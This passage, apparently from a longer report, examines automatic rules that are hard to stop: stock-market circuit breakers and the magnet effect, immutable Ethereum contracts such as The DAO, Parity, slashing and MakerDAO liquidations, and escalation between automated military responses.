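The clearest failure of a market-wide halt came in China in January 2016. The country's main share index, the CSI 300, had fallen 45 per cent between June and August 2015, and regulators wanted to prevent a repeat. Under rules that took effect on 1 January, a 5 per cent move in the index in either direction would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on the first trading day and again on the fourth. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) gives the times of these halts. The table lists them alongside the American halts of 1997.

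| Date | First threshold | Trading resumed | Second threshold | Trading time in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997, United States | 2:36 p.m. (4.5% down) | 3:06 p.m. | 3:30 p.m. (7.2% down) | 24 minutes |
| 4 January 2016, China | 1:12 p.m. (5% down) | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. (7% down) | About 6 minutes |
| 7 January 2016, China | 9:42 a.m. (5% down) | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. (7% down) | About 1 minute |

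On 7 January Chinese investors could trade for about 13 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the rule with effect from the next morning.

The thresholds were very tight for such a volatile market. In 2015 the CSI 300 was down at least 5 per cent on the day 25 separate times, whereas the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. In the United States in 1997, too, the second threshold was close to the first, and reaching it meant closing the market because it was so late in the day. Many in the industry later suspected that this had added to the selling once the first halt ended.

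Jian and colleagues see no major economic news in those four days that could explain the falls. This seems to overlook the weak factory data that came out on 4 January and the central bank's decision to guide the currency lower on the 7th. Shares would probably have fallen even without a circuit breaker. But news alone less easily explains why they fell from one threshold to the next in only about a minute on the 7th.

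### Why a threshold might attract prices

The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which prices move faster toward a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. In the simplest case, people who need to sell do so early because they may soon be unable to.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the effect does not require panic. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explains why, using two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares than they could with their own money. They can tolerate the debt as long as they can sell some shares whenever the price falls, but they can't sell when the market is closed.

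Suppose an optimist has $100 and borrows another $100 to buy $200 of shares. If the market closes and the shares are worth half as much when it reopens, the optimist has lost everything, and any larger fall would leave them unable to repay the loan. The only complete protection is to sell half the shares and repay the loan before the market closes.

The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they will do so only at a price that suits them. Suppose the optimists think a share is worth $100, the pessimists think it is worth $90, and each group has half the money. Without a circuit breaker the price would be roughly $95, but when trading halts it has to be $90. The price loses the extra $5 as it approaches the threshold. Each piece of bad news therefore lowers the price both because dividends look worse and because a halt looks nearer, which raises volatility. The effect is stronger when pessimists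 are scarce. If they had only a tenth of the money, the price would have to fall from about $99 to $90.

In the model, a circuit breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. Designers who use old data to estimate how often the price falls 5 per cent will therefore underestimate how often their new rule will halt the market. According to the 2017 draft, halts also have a benefit, as they make very large daily price ranges less likely.

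Whether a halt leaves investors better off overall depends on why they trade. It harms those who trade to share risk, because it leaves risk with people who would pay to be rid of it, but it can protect those who trade on mistaken beliefs from their own bets. Chen and colleagues concluded that a circuit breaker can raise total welfare when irrational speculation matters enough relative to risk sharing.

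In the 2017 version, the market stays closed until the end of the trading period. This fits China's 7 per cent threshold and the American 20 per cent threshold much better than it fits a 15-minute pause, which exposes an investor in debt to far less risk. If the theory is right, the pull should be strong near a threshold that closes the market and weak near one that triggers only a short pause.

### Looking for the magnet effect

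The effect is hard to measure because a price close to its threshold is usually falling fast already. A study limited to days with a halt will also tend to find acceleration because it leaves out days when prices turned back before reaching the threshold, as the S&P 500 did on 11 March 2020 after falling 6.07 per cent.

Jian and colleagues dealt with this by comparing China's four days of circuit breakers with a period that had no circuit breaker but included a fall large enough to trigger one. They used second-by-second records of index futures. As the index neared a threshold, the chance of a sudden price jump rose significantly, but not in the comparison period. Orders to trade immediately increased, while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same. They found no increase in volatility or in the chance of an ordinary fall. However, their volatility measure excluded jumps, so total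 volatility may well have risen, as Chen and colleagues predict. The study's main weakness is that the rule existed for only four days.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, likewise concluded that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility. The main opposing evidence is minute-by-minute prices from 2015, when the CSI 300 did not tend to continue to 7 per cent after passing 5 per cent. These prices help in judging how often the thresholds would have mattered, but they cannot rule out a magnet effect, because traders in 2015 had no market-wide halt to fear.

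Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined a much larger sample: 3,271 "volatility interruptions", short automatic breaks in the trading of a single security, on two major European trading venues. Trading became slower and less aggressive as prices approached the limit, and prices even began to recover before downward interruptions. The pattern was the same whether or not the venue disclosed its limits. Because every case in the sample ended in an interruption, the selection problem should have made a magnet effect easier to find, but none appeared. These breaks were short and affected one security at a time, however, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of closing a whole market.

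The four American halts of March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, are the best evidence on 15-minute market-wide pauses.

| Date | S&P 500 crossed 7% down | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group found that volatility fell after each halt to about the level of other turbulent days that spring, and that every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The index still fell further after all four halts, but there is no reason to expect a halt to prevent a fall that bad news justifies. It is also impossible to know how those mornings would have gone without a halt.

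The group also saw no magnet effect, because the index kept falling past 7 per cent and never reached 13. This reasoning is weak. A magnet effect would appear before a threshold is reached, so trading after the 7 per cent halt is evidence only about the 13 per cent threshold. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so there was almost no earlier trading to measure. The 18 March halt is more informative because the market slid for about two hours before it hit the threshold. In the last few minutes, the orders waiting at the best prices were about as large as in January for most kinds of security. Traders who feared being locked in would probably have behaved differently.

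Two other studies of that month disagree in part. The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports evidence against a magnet effect and finds that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the American halts. The federation, like the working group, represents the businesses that run circuit breakers. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries and found that price movements accelerated sharply before the limit, in most cases while trading volume fell. A faster fall on lower volume looks more like buyers waiting for the halt than sellers rushing to beat it. If so, prices can fall faster near a threshold for a different reason from the one in the model, which predicts a surge of trading.

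*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the results as inconsistent. Market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have studied single securities. Exchanges' rules also differ, and many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show what happens in the minutes before a halt. On balance, the evidence indicates that short pauses in established markets have little or no magnet effect, but China's rule probably had one.

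### The falls of 2025 and 2026

The American thresholds have not halted trading since March 2020, although the market has come close to them. On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 closed about 6 per cent down, a fall large enough to have halted trading under China's old rule.

On 5 November 2026, after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, investors sold shares tied to AI. The Dow lost more than 1,800 points (Compton, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, 2026), and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, its largest daily drop in 19 months (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). This almost certainly didn't trigger a market-wide halt, which depends on the broader S&P 500 rather than the Nasdaq and requires a 7 per cent fall. The chip makers Nvidia and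 Advanced Micro Devices lost 9 and 17 per cent, but trading in an individual share pauses based on how fast its price falls, so these daily losses don't show whether either was paused.

### What separates the halts that worked from those that did not

Market-wide halts have been rare, so any comparison is tentative, but the failures follow two patterns. In 1997 and in China, a first pause left the market close to a threshold that would shut it for the day. In the second half of the flash crash and in August 2015, some participants or securities stopped trading while the rest of the market continued.

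The gap between thresholds matters most in combination with what happens at the next one. China left two percentage points between a short pause and closure. The United States leaves six points between its first two thresholds, and the second triggers only another 15-minute halt. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 came within one point of that second threshold before turning back. Nobody has yet seen how American traders behave near a 20 per cent fall, which would close the market, and the MWCB Working Group declined to draw any conclusion about it.

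The right length for a trading halt depends on what has gone wrong. Five seconds was enough in 2010, when the E-mini had run out of buyers and trading programs could return quickly. Investors need longer to judge the economic effects of a pandemic, and a pause can't resolve that uncertainty anyway. But a longer halt also gives indebted investors more reason to sell before it starts.

A published threshold lets traders plan for a halt, including by selling ahead of it, but Clapham's results suggest that hiding the threshold would change little. Experience with the rule may be more valuable. American stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt of March 2020, and the working group thought practice was one of the reasons. Chinese investors, by contrast, met both the pause and the closure on the rule's first day. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of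 Filing* (2022) made the American rules permanent, and the SEC obtained the exchange's commitment to join every industry-wide test and help produce a report after any future halt. Exchanges can learn in this way because they lose some trading time to a badly judged halt and can change the thresholds afterwards.

Coordination was imperfect even in March 2020. CME did not receive the automatic message, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during the four delays combined. A mismatch in price limits may also have made the mornings worse. CME did not let the main stock futures fall more than 5 per cent overnight, and they had reached that limit before three of the four halts. Anyone who wanted to sell at a lower price had to wait for the stock market to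 open, and on 16 March the index was down more than 7 per cent one second after the open. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent. It now also reopens futures five minutes before shares, so that investors have a price to go by when the stock market restarts.

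## What happens when smart contracts enforce rules that nobody can stop?

Stock exchanges can rewrite a trading-halt rule that works badly, but some smart contracts have rules that nobody can change. The best-documented cases come from Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015 whose currency is ether.

### What makes a contract final

Thousands of computers hold copies of Ethereum's ledger and run the programs stored on it, called smart contracts. If the owner of one computer changes a contract or a balance, the others reject the altered copy. As a result, even a contract's author can't change it after publishing it, unless its code allows changes or the network's members agree to one.

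Rodrigues (2018), in *Law and the Blockchain*, gives the example of a smart contract that pays somebody nine ether if the Dow reaches 30,000. If two people made the same bet on paper and something unforeseen happened, such as the publisher discontinuing the index, a court would decide what they owed each other. Rodrigues argues that a smart contract has no such "legal intervention point". A judge can't order the program to stop, and can order a party to hand over money only if the parties' identities are known.

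Many contracts can still be stopped or changed. An administrator may hold a key, which works like a secret password, that can pause the contract or freeze an account. Developers can also make a contract upgradeable by having it pass each request to a second program, which the administrator can replace. Some entire blockchains have similar controls. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains that found 16 with working functions for freezing funds and another 19 that could add them with small changes.

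### The DAO

The DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) was an investment fund run by a smart contract instead of managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance. *The DAO*, Gerard's scathing account of the affair, reports that the fund opened on 30 April 2016, raised over $150 million from about 11,000 people and held 14 per cent of all ether. The fund advertised "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code".

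The DAO's contract had a flaw: it paid out money before updating its records. Suppose an investor has 100 ether in the fund and withdraws it all. If the recipient is another program, that program can request a second withdrawal as soon as the first arrives, while the recorded balance is still 100. Ten rounds would yield 1,000 ether. Programmers described the bug publicly on 9 June, and three days later one of The DAO's creators wrote that no funds were at risk. On 17 June an attacker took 3.6 million ether, which WithSecure (2016) valued at about $53 million, a third of the fund.

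The investors could not repair the contract in time, because any change required two weeks of consensus among them. But another rule in the contract delayed the attacker. The stolen ether had gone into a "child" fund, and nobody could withdraw from a new child fund for at least 27 days. On the day of the attack, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) explained this delay in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* and presented a plan to use the time.

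The plan was a "soft fork", a software update under which the network would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds. Eleven days later, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the update would let attackers make the network's computers run long calculations without paying for them, which would crowd out legitimate transactions.

That left a "hard fork", a change to the ledger's rules that would return the ether to the investors. The Ethereum Foundation's *To Fork or Not to Fork* (2016) announced that an online poll, weighted by ether holdings, would decide whether Geth, a leading program for running the network, adopted the fork by default. The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, and the investors recovered their money. Some members rejected it and kept running the old rules. Their ledger, on which the theft was never reversed, became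 a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

### Why nobody rescued the Parity wallets

Parity Technologies supplied wallets that required several people to approve a payment. To save computing costs, the wallets shared one library contract that held most of their code. Nobody had initialised this library, so on 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 was able to initialise it, become its owner and then destroy it. According to Parity's own report, quoted by Sophos, this made it impossible to move the 513,774 ether held in 587 wallets. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* notes that somebody had pointed out the problem in August. Parity had treated the suggestion as an enhancement and postponed it to a later update.

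A researcher quoted in Fortune (2017) thought only a hard fork could restore the library. Developers drafted proposals for one, but the community never agreed, and the ether is still frozen.

On the merits, the Parity owners arguably had the better case. Returning their money would have taken nothing from anybody, whereas the first fork overrode a transfer that some people regarded as valid under the contract's own terms. Several other differences probably mattered more:

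- **Size.** The attacker on The DAO took nearly 5 per cent of all ether. The Parity freeze affected less than 1 per cent.
- **Influence.** Gerard points out that several leading figures at the Ethereum Foundation were curators of The DAO or had invested heavily in it.
- **A deadline.** The attacker would eventually have been able to spend the stolen ether, so the community had to decide. The Parity ether was going nowhere, and putting off the decision cost the other members nothing.
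- **Experience.** By 2017 everybody knew that a disputed fork could split the currency.

Two cases can't establish which of these was decisive. Later events on other blockchains suggest that the number of people who must agree also matters. In May 2025 thieves robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, the operators who approve its transactions, froze $162 million of the proceeds, and holders of 90.9 per cent of the voting stake then supported a recovery. In December 2025 the smaller Gnosis Chain carried out a hard fork over only $9.4 million. Elem and Talmon list both cases. A group may still be able to reverse an outcome that no single person can, and the commitment is weaker when that group is smaller and better organised.

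The slogan "code is law" expresses the opposite view, that whatever a contract's code permits is legitimate. Courts have mostly not accepted it. Blockworks' *‘Code is law,’ revisited, in new feature doc* describes how Ontario courts treated a 2021 exploit of the protocol Indexed Finance as theft and American prosecutors charged the suspect over exploits worth about $65 million. He was still at large in October 2025, so the courts had recovered nothing from him. In May 2025, a federal judge threw out a trader's convictions in a case over the trading platform Mango Markets because the evidence did not support the verdict, but did not rule that code overrides the law. Negotiation has sometimes worked better than prosecution. In 2023, the attacker of the lender Euler gave back nearly everything after negotiations.

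### Slashing, an automatic penalty in daily use

Slashing is the nearest thing to a working version of Schelling's precommitment, and it has inspired proposals that AI agents post deposits. Ethereum relies on validators, who each deposit at least 32 ether. They take turns proposing blocks (batches of transactions) and vote on the blocks that others propose. Ethereum's official guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three offences that lead to slashing:

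- proposing two different blocks for the same turn;
- voting for two candidates for the same block;
- casting a vote that "surrounds" another one, which in effect attempts to change history.

Every message carries its sender's cryptographic signature, so two contradictory messages from the same sender prove guilt without a sensor having to interpret an ambiguous signal. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) gives the formal version of this property, called "accountable safety". If the network ever approves contradictory ledgers, the signatures must identify at least a set number of offenders and, except with negligible probability, no honest validators.

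The penalty has three steps:

1. Once a block includes the evidence, the network destroys 1/4096 of the validator's deposit, or 0.0078 ether out of 32.
2. The validator must leave, which takes 36 days. During that time it loses about 0.05 ether for failing to vote, according to the staking company Figment's *Beyond the Basics*.
3. On day 18 the network takes a further amount that depends on how many others it has slashed.

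eth2book's *Slashing* gives the formula for the last step. If B is the validator's deposit, S is the total deposit of everybody slashed from 18 days before to 18 days after, and T is all the ether that validators have deposited, the extra penalty is

min(B, 3SB/T).

Validators had deposited 43.8 million ether by the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). The table applies the formula to a validator with 32 ether.

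| Deposits slashed in the same period | Extra penalty | Ether lost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 validators with 32 ether each | 0.009% | 0.003 |
| 1% of all deposits | 3% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 15% | 4.8 |
| One-third or more | 100% | 32 |

A lone offender loses about 0.06 ether, or 0.2 per cent of the deposit, while participants in an attack by a third of the network lose everything. A single offence could be an accident or part of an attack, but many at once are more likely to be an attack, so the size of the group is a rough measure of intent.

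Rated Network's *Slashings*, which lists cases up to at least March 2026, counts 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents. stakefish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026* (2026) reports over 900,000 active validators, so there has been about one slashed validator for every 1,600 now active. Slashed validators are an even smaller share of all validators that have ever taken part, because many have since left.

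Operator mistakes caused nearly all of these slashings. eth2book attributes every slashing but one, as far as anyone can tell, to somebody running the same validator on two machines at once, perhaps as a backup. On 10 September 2025, for example, the network slashed 39 validators belonging to the company Ankr. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) traced this to a maintenance error that had started a second copy. Monitoring staff noticed at 13:17, and Ankr shut down its machines 28 minutes later, too late to save any of the 39. Nobody could stop or refund the penalties, but they were small enough to bear, totalling a little over 2 ether if each validator had deposited 32.

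These cases are not false triggers in the strict sense, since the validators did sign contradictory messages. The rule is meant to stop attacks, but it also punishes accidents. Detection errors seem to be very rare. *Don't Trust, Verify* traced every apparent missed violation on a popular Ethereum-tracking website to the website's own recording errors. The website had shown more than 75 per cent of punishable acts going unpunished. Detection is also fast. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) examined the first 248 slashings and found that 81 per cent of the offences were detected within ten turns, or about two minutes.

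### Does the low number show deterrence?

Slashing meets most of the theory's conditions for deterrence. Everybody can read the rule, see that it is in force, and comply by running ordinary software on one machine. But the low number of offenders is weak evidence that the threat deters people. Working software never signs contradictory messages, so offences would be rare even without a penalty.

Solana, a rival blockchain, offers a partial comparison. It has relied on its members to agree on a punishment after an offence, and according to Helius, a company that serves Solana's developers, they had never slashed a validator. That could equally reflect good behaviour or lax enforcement. Ethereum's most important penalty is also untested. An attack by a third of the network would put 14.6 million ether at risk, worth tens of billions of dollars, and nobody knows how many people would have tried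 it if the penalty were smaller.

eth2book records only one deliberate offence, in which a validator broke the rule to attack a relay, a service that passes blocks from the firms that assemble them to the validators that propose them. At the time, a lone offender stood to lose little more than 1 ether, because the first penalty was 1/32 of the deposit. A penalty that small can deter only lone offenders with little to gain.

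Ethereum's developers have since made the first penalty 128 times smaller. They wanted large operators to merge their many validators into fewer, bigger ones, and the old penalty made that risky. In a design note, mikeneuder calls slashed amounts a "credible threat" but warns against deterring people from useful changes. This is indirect evidence that penalties influence behaviour, though these operators were honest.

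The formula's weakness is that it heavily punishes honest validators when the same fault affects many of them. Suppose 40 per cent of validators run the same program and a bug makes all of them sign twice. Each would lose its whole deposit, although none intended any harm. For this reason, Ethereum's guide says that the rules should strongly discourage any single program from becoming dominant. If such a bug struck anyway, the victims would surely demand a fork like the one that rescued The DAO. Attackers who expected such a rescue would have a reason to make their attack look like a bug.

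Somebody who steals a validator's keys can also use the penalty to extort its owner. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) shows that the thief can credibly threaten to get the victim slashed if the victim tries to leave. The threat is credible partly because the victim has nobody to appeal to. It is much less serious for a single validator now that the first penalty has been cut, but a thief with the keys to several per cent of the network could still do great damage.

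### How forced sales feed on themselves

Slashing a validator, which means confiscating some of its stake as a penalty, does not make other validators more likely to break the rules. But when a blockchain loan is enforced, that can push another loan into default.

A borrower typically deposits ether as collateral and receives a smaller sum in another currency. If the value of the collateral falls to, say, 150 per cent of the debt, the contract sells it, which is called liquidation. Suppose ether trades at $200 and four borrowers have each deposited 1,000 ether. They owe $120,000, $116,000, $112,000 and $100,000, so the contract will sell their collateral when the price of ether falls to $180, $174, $168 and $150 respectively. Each sale of 1,000 ether lowers the market price by $8. Bad news then lowers the price to $180.

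| Event | Price afterwards | Next forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | $180 | First borrower, at $180 |
| Sale of the first borrower's ether | $172 | Second borrower, at $174 |
| Sale of the second borrower's ether | $164 | Third borrower, at $168 |
| Sale of the third borrower's ether | $156 | None; the fourth is safe until $150 |

The news alone would have lowered the price by 10 per cent, but the sales bring the total fall to 22 per cent. If there were more buyers and each sale lowered the price by only $5, the first sale would bring the price to $175 and the cascade would stop there. Each loan contract works as designed in both cases. The outcomes differ because of the depth of the market, which no single contract controls.

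More generally, if each forced sale sets off n others on average, and n is below 1, one initial sale leads to 1/(1 − n) sales in total. That is 2 sales when n is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven crypto crashes and classes the process as "subcritical", meaning that n stays below 1, but it could measure n in only one of them, the October 2025 crash.

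### MakerDAO, March 2020

MakerDAO lends Dai, a currency meant to stay at one dollar, against collateral held in "vaults". When a vault's collateral falls below the required level, the contract auctions it to bots called keepers. On 12 March 2020, the day US stock trading halted for the second time that month, ether began to fall, losing more than 50 per cent of its value in 36 hours.

So many people tried to move their ether at once that the network clogged and fees soared. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that the crash set off 4,447 auctions covering about 1,200 vaults, and that only about four keepers were active. One had technical trouble, another ran out of Dai, and the other two began bidding almost nothing. Many of these bids won because nobody outbid them.

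The auctions closed after ten minutes without a higher bid. In *Episode 77*, the notes of a call the project held during the crash, one participant asks whether $0 is a valid bid, which it was. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* calculated that bidders obtained over $8 million of ether essentially for free, and that some borrowers lost all of their collateral. The system was left about 5.4 million Dai short and covered the gap by creating and selling new tokens, at the expense of existing holders.

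Congestion also delayed the price feeds, known as oracles, that supply the contract with the price of ether. The delay gave some borrowers time to add collateral, but many could not use it because their transactions did not go through.

MakerDAO's token holders voted within days to change the auction settings, and they later replaced the auction system. According to ChainSecurity's *Liquidations 2.0*, an audit of the new code, the price now starts high and falls until somebody buys, and bidders can borrow the money they need within the same transaction. This lets more people take part, but the design still needs somebody to bid.

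### The crash of 10 October 2025

The largest cascade so far began with news that the United States would impose heavy tariffs on Chinese imports. Exchanges closed, within 24 hours, over $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), and Bitcoin fell to 18 per cent below its record high. Many of these exchanges are ordinary companies that run their own software, so the episode is better evidence about automatic liquidation in general than about smart contracts.

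Prices gave no useful warning of the cascade. Before some market collapses, each price becomes more closely tied to the previous one. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) looked for this sign using 39 variants of its test and found it in four. In the same data, the value of outstanding bets fell by 24.6 per cent during the cascade. In the comparison of seven crashes, the sign appeared in prices before five but not before the cascade or the February 2025 crash, both of which followed tariff news, so a supervisor relying on it would have missed the worst case.

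The cascade also affected traders whose bets were winning. A futures exchange pays winners with the losers' money. If prices fall so fast that a loser's deposit is gone before the exchange can close the bet, the exchange draws on an insurance fund. When the fund runs out, the exchange forcibly closes winners' bets, a step called auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes 10 and 11 October as the largest use of this step ever, on several exchanges at once. On one of them, Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed positions worth $2.05 billion, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) identifies large waves of these closures within five minutes.

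Those traders had broken no rule. Some were probably relying on the winning bet to offset losses elsewhere, so closing it would have exposed them to further losses. Hyperliquid's outstanding bets were still almost 50 per cent lower when *Autodeleveraging* appeared, while some rivals had recovered. The forced closures may have driven customers away, but those rivals had also used forced closures, so other causes are possible.

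### Do emergency pauses help?

In June 2016, the month of the attack on The DAO, a lawyer argued on the blog Hacking Distributed that smart contracts need escape hatches (*Posts from June 2016*, 2016). Buterin advised against putting more than about $10 million into a contract unless the community could easily fork it. His limit would cap the harm from each error without making errors rarer.

Most large projects have since adopted emergency powers. Elem and Talmon studied 705 exploits and estimate that such powers could have addressed about $10 billion of losses between 2016 and 2026. That figure is the total at stake in cases where the powers were suitable, not the amount saved. They sort the powers by who can use them.

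| Who can act | Example | Sum involved |
|---|---|---|
| A few keyholders | BNB Chain's operators halt the whole network, October 2022 | $570 million |
| An appointed committee | Poly Network coordinates validators and recovers the money, August 2021 | $611 million |
| A vote or a wider agreement | Sui's validators vote on the Cetus funds, May 2025 | $162 million |

Response times differed systematically between these groups. Keyholders can be expected to act faster than voters, and the difference can matter a great deal. MakerDAO's auctions closed after ten minutes, but its rules imposed a two-day wait before it could create new tokens to cover the shortfall. Some attacks take only a single transaction, in which case even an alert keyholder can only limit what the thief does next.

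A pause also harms bystanders. For instance, stopping an entire lending service prevents borrowers from repaying while their collateral loses value. Elem and Talmon found that narrow measures, such as freezing one account or one function, contained losses at least as successfully as broad ones and were slightly faster at the median. But teams may choose narrow measures for incidents that are easier to contain, so this does not prove that narrow measures are as effective as broad ones for the same incident.

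The distribution of losses strengthens the case for some override. It has a heavy tail, with an exponent of about 1.33. In an ideal distribution of that shape, the worst 1 per cent of incidents cause nearly a third of all losses. A pause that usually achieves little could therefore be worthwhile if it stopped one catastrophe.

But the key can also be misused. Anyone who steals it gains its power, and its rightful holder may use it for purposes other than stopping thieves. Elem and Talmon's examples include the issuer of the digital dollar Tether freezing $182 million connected with Venezuela's state oil company, and the crypto project WLFI blacklisting the investor Justin Sun, with $107 million at stake. Whether or not those decisions were justified, a few people made them, which is what smart contracts were supposed to prevent.

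A newer approach tries to block attacks before they happen. Developers write down conditions that should never occur, such as a healthy account becoming eligible for liquidation within one transaction. The Credible Layer, a system that the Linea network adopted in January 2026, simulates every transaction and drops any that would violate one of these conditions. Elem and Talmon describe it as free of false positives "by construction", but that is true only if the developers chose the right conditions. If they chose badly, the system would block innocent users every time they met the condition, and none of those blocks would be counted as false positives.

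### Can flaws be proved away?

Immutable contracts also become more vulnerable as attackers improve, because their code can't be updated. AI agents have become much better at finding flaws in software, and contract code is easy to search because it is often public and short. *Ethereum Gossipsub Bug Reveals Security Risks Beyond Consensus* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI helped discover a bug that let attackers remotely crash software that Ethereum's validators depend on. Developers could repair that bug, which was in the network's own software, but they couldn't repair one in a contract with no administrator.

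Defenders of unstoppable contracts can reply that AI will find the flaws first, or prove that there are none. Formal verification means specifying precisely what a program must do and then proving mathematically that it always does it. This used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Most smart contracts are far smaller than an operating system, so the work required is no longer a good reason to leave a valuable one unverified.

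However, a proof shows only that code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. The cases above differ in how much a proof would have helped. For The DAO, the obvious specification that nobody may withdraw more than their balance would have been enough. The flawed code violates that rule, so an attempt to prove the code correct would have failed and exposed the bug.

With Parity, much would have depended on how the specification was worded. The code satisfied the sensible-sounding rule "Only the owner may destroy the library", because devops199 had become the owner. The specification would also have needed to say that no stranger could become the owner, or that nobody could destroy a library on which other people's wallets depended.

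The failure of MakerDAO's auctions would have been even harder to prevent by verifying the code. The rules allowed bids of zero and the highest bidder won, so a complete proof of the auction code would have certified the result. To rule it out, the designers would have had to foresee that the network might clog and the keepers might run out of money. They could have written into the specification that the auctions assumed a working network and funded keepers, but a proof could not have guaranteed that keepers would bid in a crisis.

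The new proofs have the same limit. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, if they run as a single thread. That guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or establish that the program's purpose is sensible. Rodrigues observes that people can't write a contract that covers every future event, and the same is true of a specification. A proof can justify removing an override that exists only to handle coding errors, but not one that exists for events nobody thought to specify.

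## What happens when the target of an automatic response strikes back?

Validators that lose a deposit to slashing cannot retaliate, but a state that suffers a cyberattack or a missile strike usually can, and it may have automated its own response. Its system may then treat the first system's penalty as a violation, so that each response triggers the next.

### Two systems and one error

Suppose country A's system makes a mistake and does 100 units of harm to country B. B's system automatically responds with b times that harm, and A's system responds with a times the harm B's response did. Each round, in which both sides respond once, multiplies the harm by ab. The exchange dies out if ab is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If ab is exactly 1, the two sides repeat the same blows forever, as two tit-for-tat players can after one accidental defection.

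In the table, A's factor is 1.25 throughout, and only B's factor changes.

| Round | B's response (b = 0.6) | A's response | B's response (b = 1.2) | A's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 75 | 120 | 150 |
| 2 | 45 | 56 | 180 | 225 |
| 3 | 34 | 42 | 270 | 338 |
| 4 | 25 | 32 | 405 | 506 |
| 5 | 19 | 24 | 608 | 759 |

When b is 0.6, the product ab is 0.75, and the exchange dies out because B responds with restraint, even though A overreacts every time. But the total harm, including the original error of 100, is 100(1 + b)/(1 − ab), or 640. When b is 1.2, the product is 1.5, and A's fifth response is more than seven times the original error.

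A country cannot tell whether its system is safe by studying that system alone, because the result also depends on the other side's factor, which is probably secret. The exchange can grow even if neither side intends to overreact. If both mean to respond in proportion but overestimate the damage they have suffered by 20 per cent, both factors are 1.2 and their product is 1.44, which is above 1.

People in charge could lower their side's factor partway through if they suspected an error, but an irrevocable system would keep the factor it started with. Speed also matters because people need time to suspect an error. When the two sides' factors multiply to 1.5, A's sixth response is more than ten times the original error. Those six rounds contain 12 responses, which would take 12 days if officials needed a day for each decision and 12 seconds if machines needed a second. *Algorithmic Stability*,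 from the American think tank CSIS, mentions the fear of such "flash wars", a name that recalls the flash crash.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme version. Leaders show toughness in negotiations by tightening their defence policies and encoding them in fleets of drones. The drones' counterattacks are too strong, so each one crosses another of the enemy's red lines. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult in practice and also look weak to their own people. The scenario ends with almost everybody dead. It is fictional and has no estimate of its likelihood, but it illustrates a product above 1 and gives a plausible reason why politicians might choose one.

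Setting a minimum harm that triggers a response and a maximum size for the response would prevent the exchange in the table. Suppose both systems ignore any harm below 60 and never respond with more than 50. B's system responds to the original error with 50, A's system ignores this, and the exchange ends. But an adversary can then do almost 60 units of harm at a time without being punished, and a response of 50 may not deter a large attack.

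### When both sides bind themselves first

Two commitments can also conflict without any error. Schelling's driver gains by throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver can still steer. Suppose two states are in a dispute, and each can install a machine that prevents it from giving way. The table gives made-up payoffs.

| | B stays flexible | B has committed |
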